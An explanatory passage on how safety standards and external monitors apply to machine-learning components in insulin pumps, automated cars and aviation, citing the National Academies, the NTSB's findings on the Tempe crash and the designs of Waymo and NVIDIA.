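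A safety rule for an insulin pump has to account for insulin already delivered, just as a braking rule has to account for speed. Insulin keeps working for hours after delivery, so if the rule stops the pump only when measured blood sugar falls below a threshold, the patient may already have too much insulin in the body. With a model of how the body absorbs insulin, engineers can write a rule that accounts for this without interpreting anything inside the network. The rule's reliability depends on how well the model fits that patient and how accurate the glucose sensor is.

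### What the rules require and what they only advise

The established rules for safety-critical systems come from a family of functional-safety standards. According to the National Academies, IEC 61508 sets out the basic requirements and other standards adapt them, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62425 for railways. Engineers have to analyse the hazards, specify what each safety function must do, and verify that it does so. The required safety integrity level ranges from 1 to 4, depending on the stakes. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls level 4. A higher level requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and tighter restrictions on design and operation.

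A fixed limiter fits this process well, but a learned component does not. The National Academies conclude that what is known about safeguarding conventional software is not generally compatible with machine learning that doesn't start from a specification. They report that many current standards don't directly address machine learning, and that some forbid certain uses of it. In a sector with such a ban, adding a good monitor would not by itself make a network acceptable.

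Functional safety also deals mainly with faults, whereas a network can cause an accident without any component failing. Uber's system in Tempe reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It followed its design, which was inadequate for a person crossing in the middle of a block. The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities. It complements ISO 26262, and a car with learned perception needs both kinds of analysis.

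Other documents are advisory. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sets no requirements. The National Academies cite it for the view that learned components need a more specialised approach than existing safety processes provide. ASTM F3269 is also advisory, because ASTM standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract adopts them. In 2022, He and colleagues described certification standards for learned aviation components as still under development. In 2025, the National Academies wrote that standards bodies were only beginning to set out ways to reduce the risks of machine learning.

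Public testing of automated cars had even fewer rules at the time of the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that federal guidance offered no means of evaluating an automated driving system, that developers submitted safety self-assessments voluntarily, and that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests. In 2019 it recommended that the federal road-safety regulator make the self-assessments mandatory and check whether each developer's plan included adequate safeguards. The NTSB can't impose such rules. Its recommendations concern how developers manage risk and supervise operators, and they don't prescribe a particular monitor.

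The designs of Waymo and NVIDIA show what two leading firms consider necessary, not what a regulator has tested and accepted. Both firms have kept some check outside the learned driver, even though each has an interest in presenting that driver as capable. This is some evidence that engineers who have seen the failures don't yet trust an end-to-end network alone. It is weaker evidence that the checks work, because neither firm has published how often its checks miss errors or intervene needlessly, which we would need to compare them with the monitors researchers have tested.

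The National Academies direct their main criticism at both professions. They write that machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and that developers have already deployed systems in public without ensuring that the systems have properties that would keep people safe. Their first finding is that the two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them for machine learning to deliver its benefits safely. They call for joint research on AI that acts in the physical world, with national support like that which the United States gave in the 2000s to combining computers with physical machines.

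They also recommend designing systems on the assumption that perception will often be uncertain. A car that meets something unfamiliar should increase its margin of safety, for instance by slowing down and leaving more space. A van that needs 43 m to stop from 20 m/s needs only 13 m from 10 m/s. Slowing down gives its perception system another 30 m to recognise a pedestrian, but delays the van whenever the unfamiliar object turns out to be harmless.
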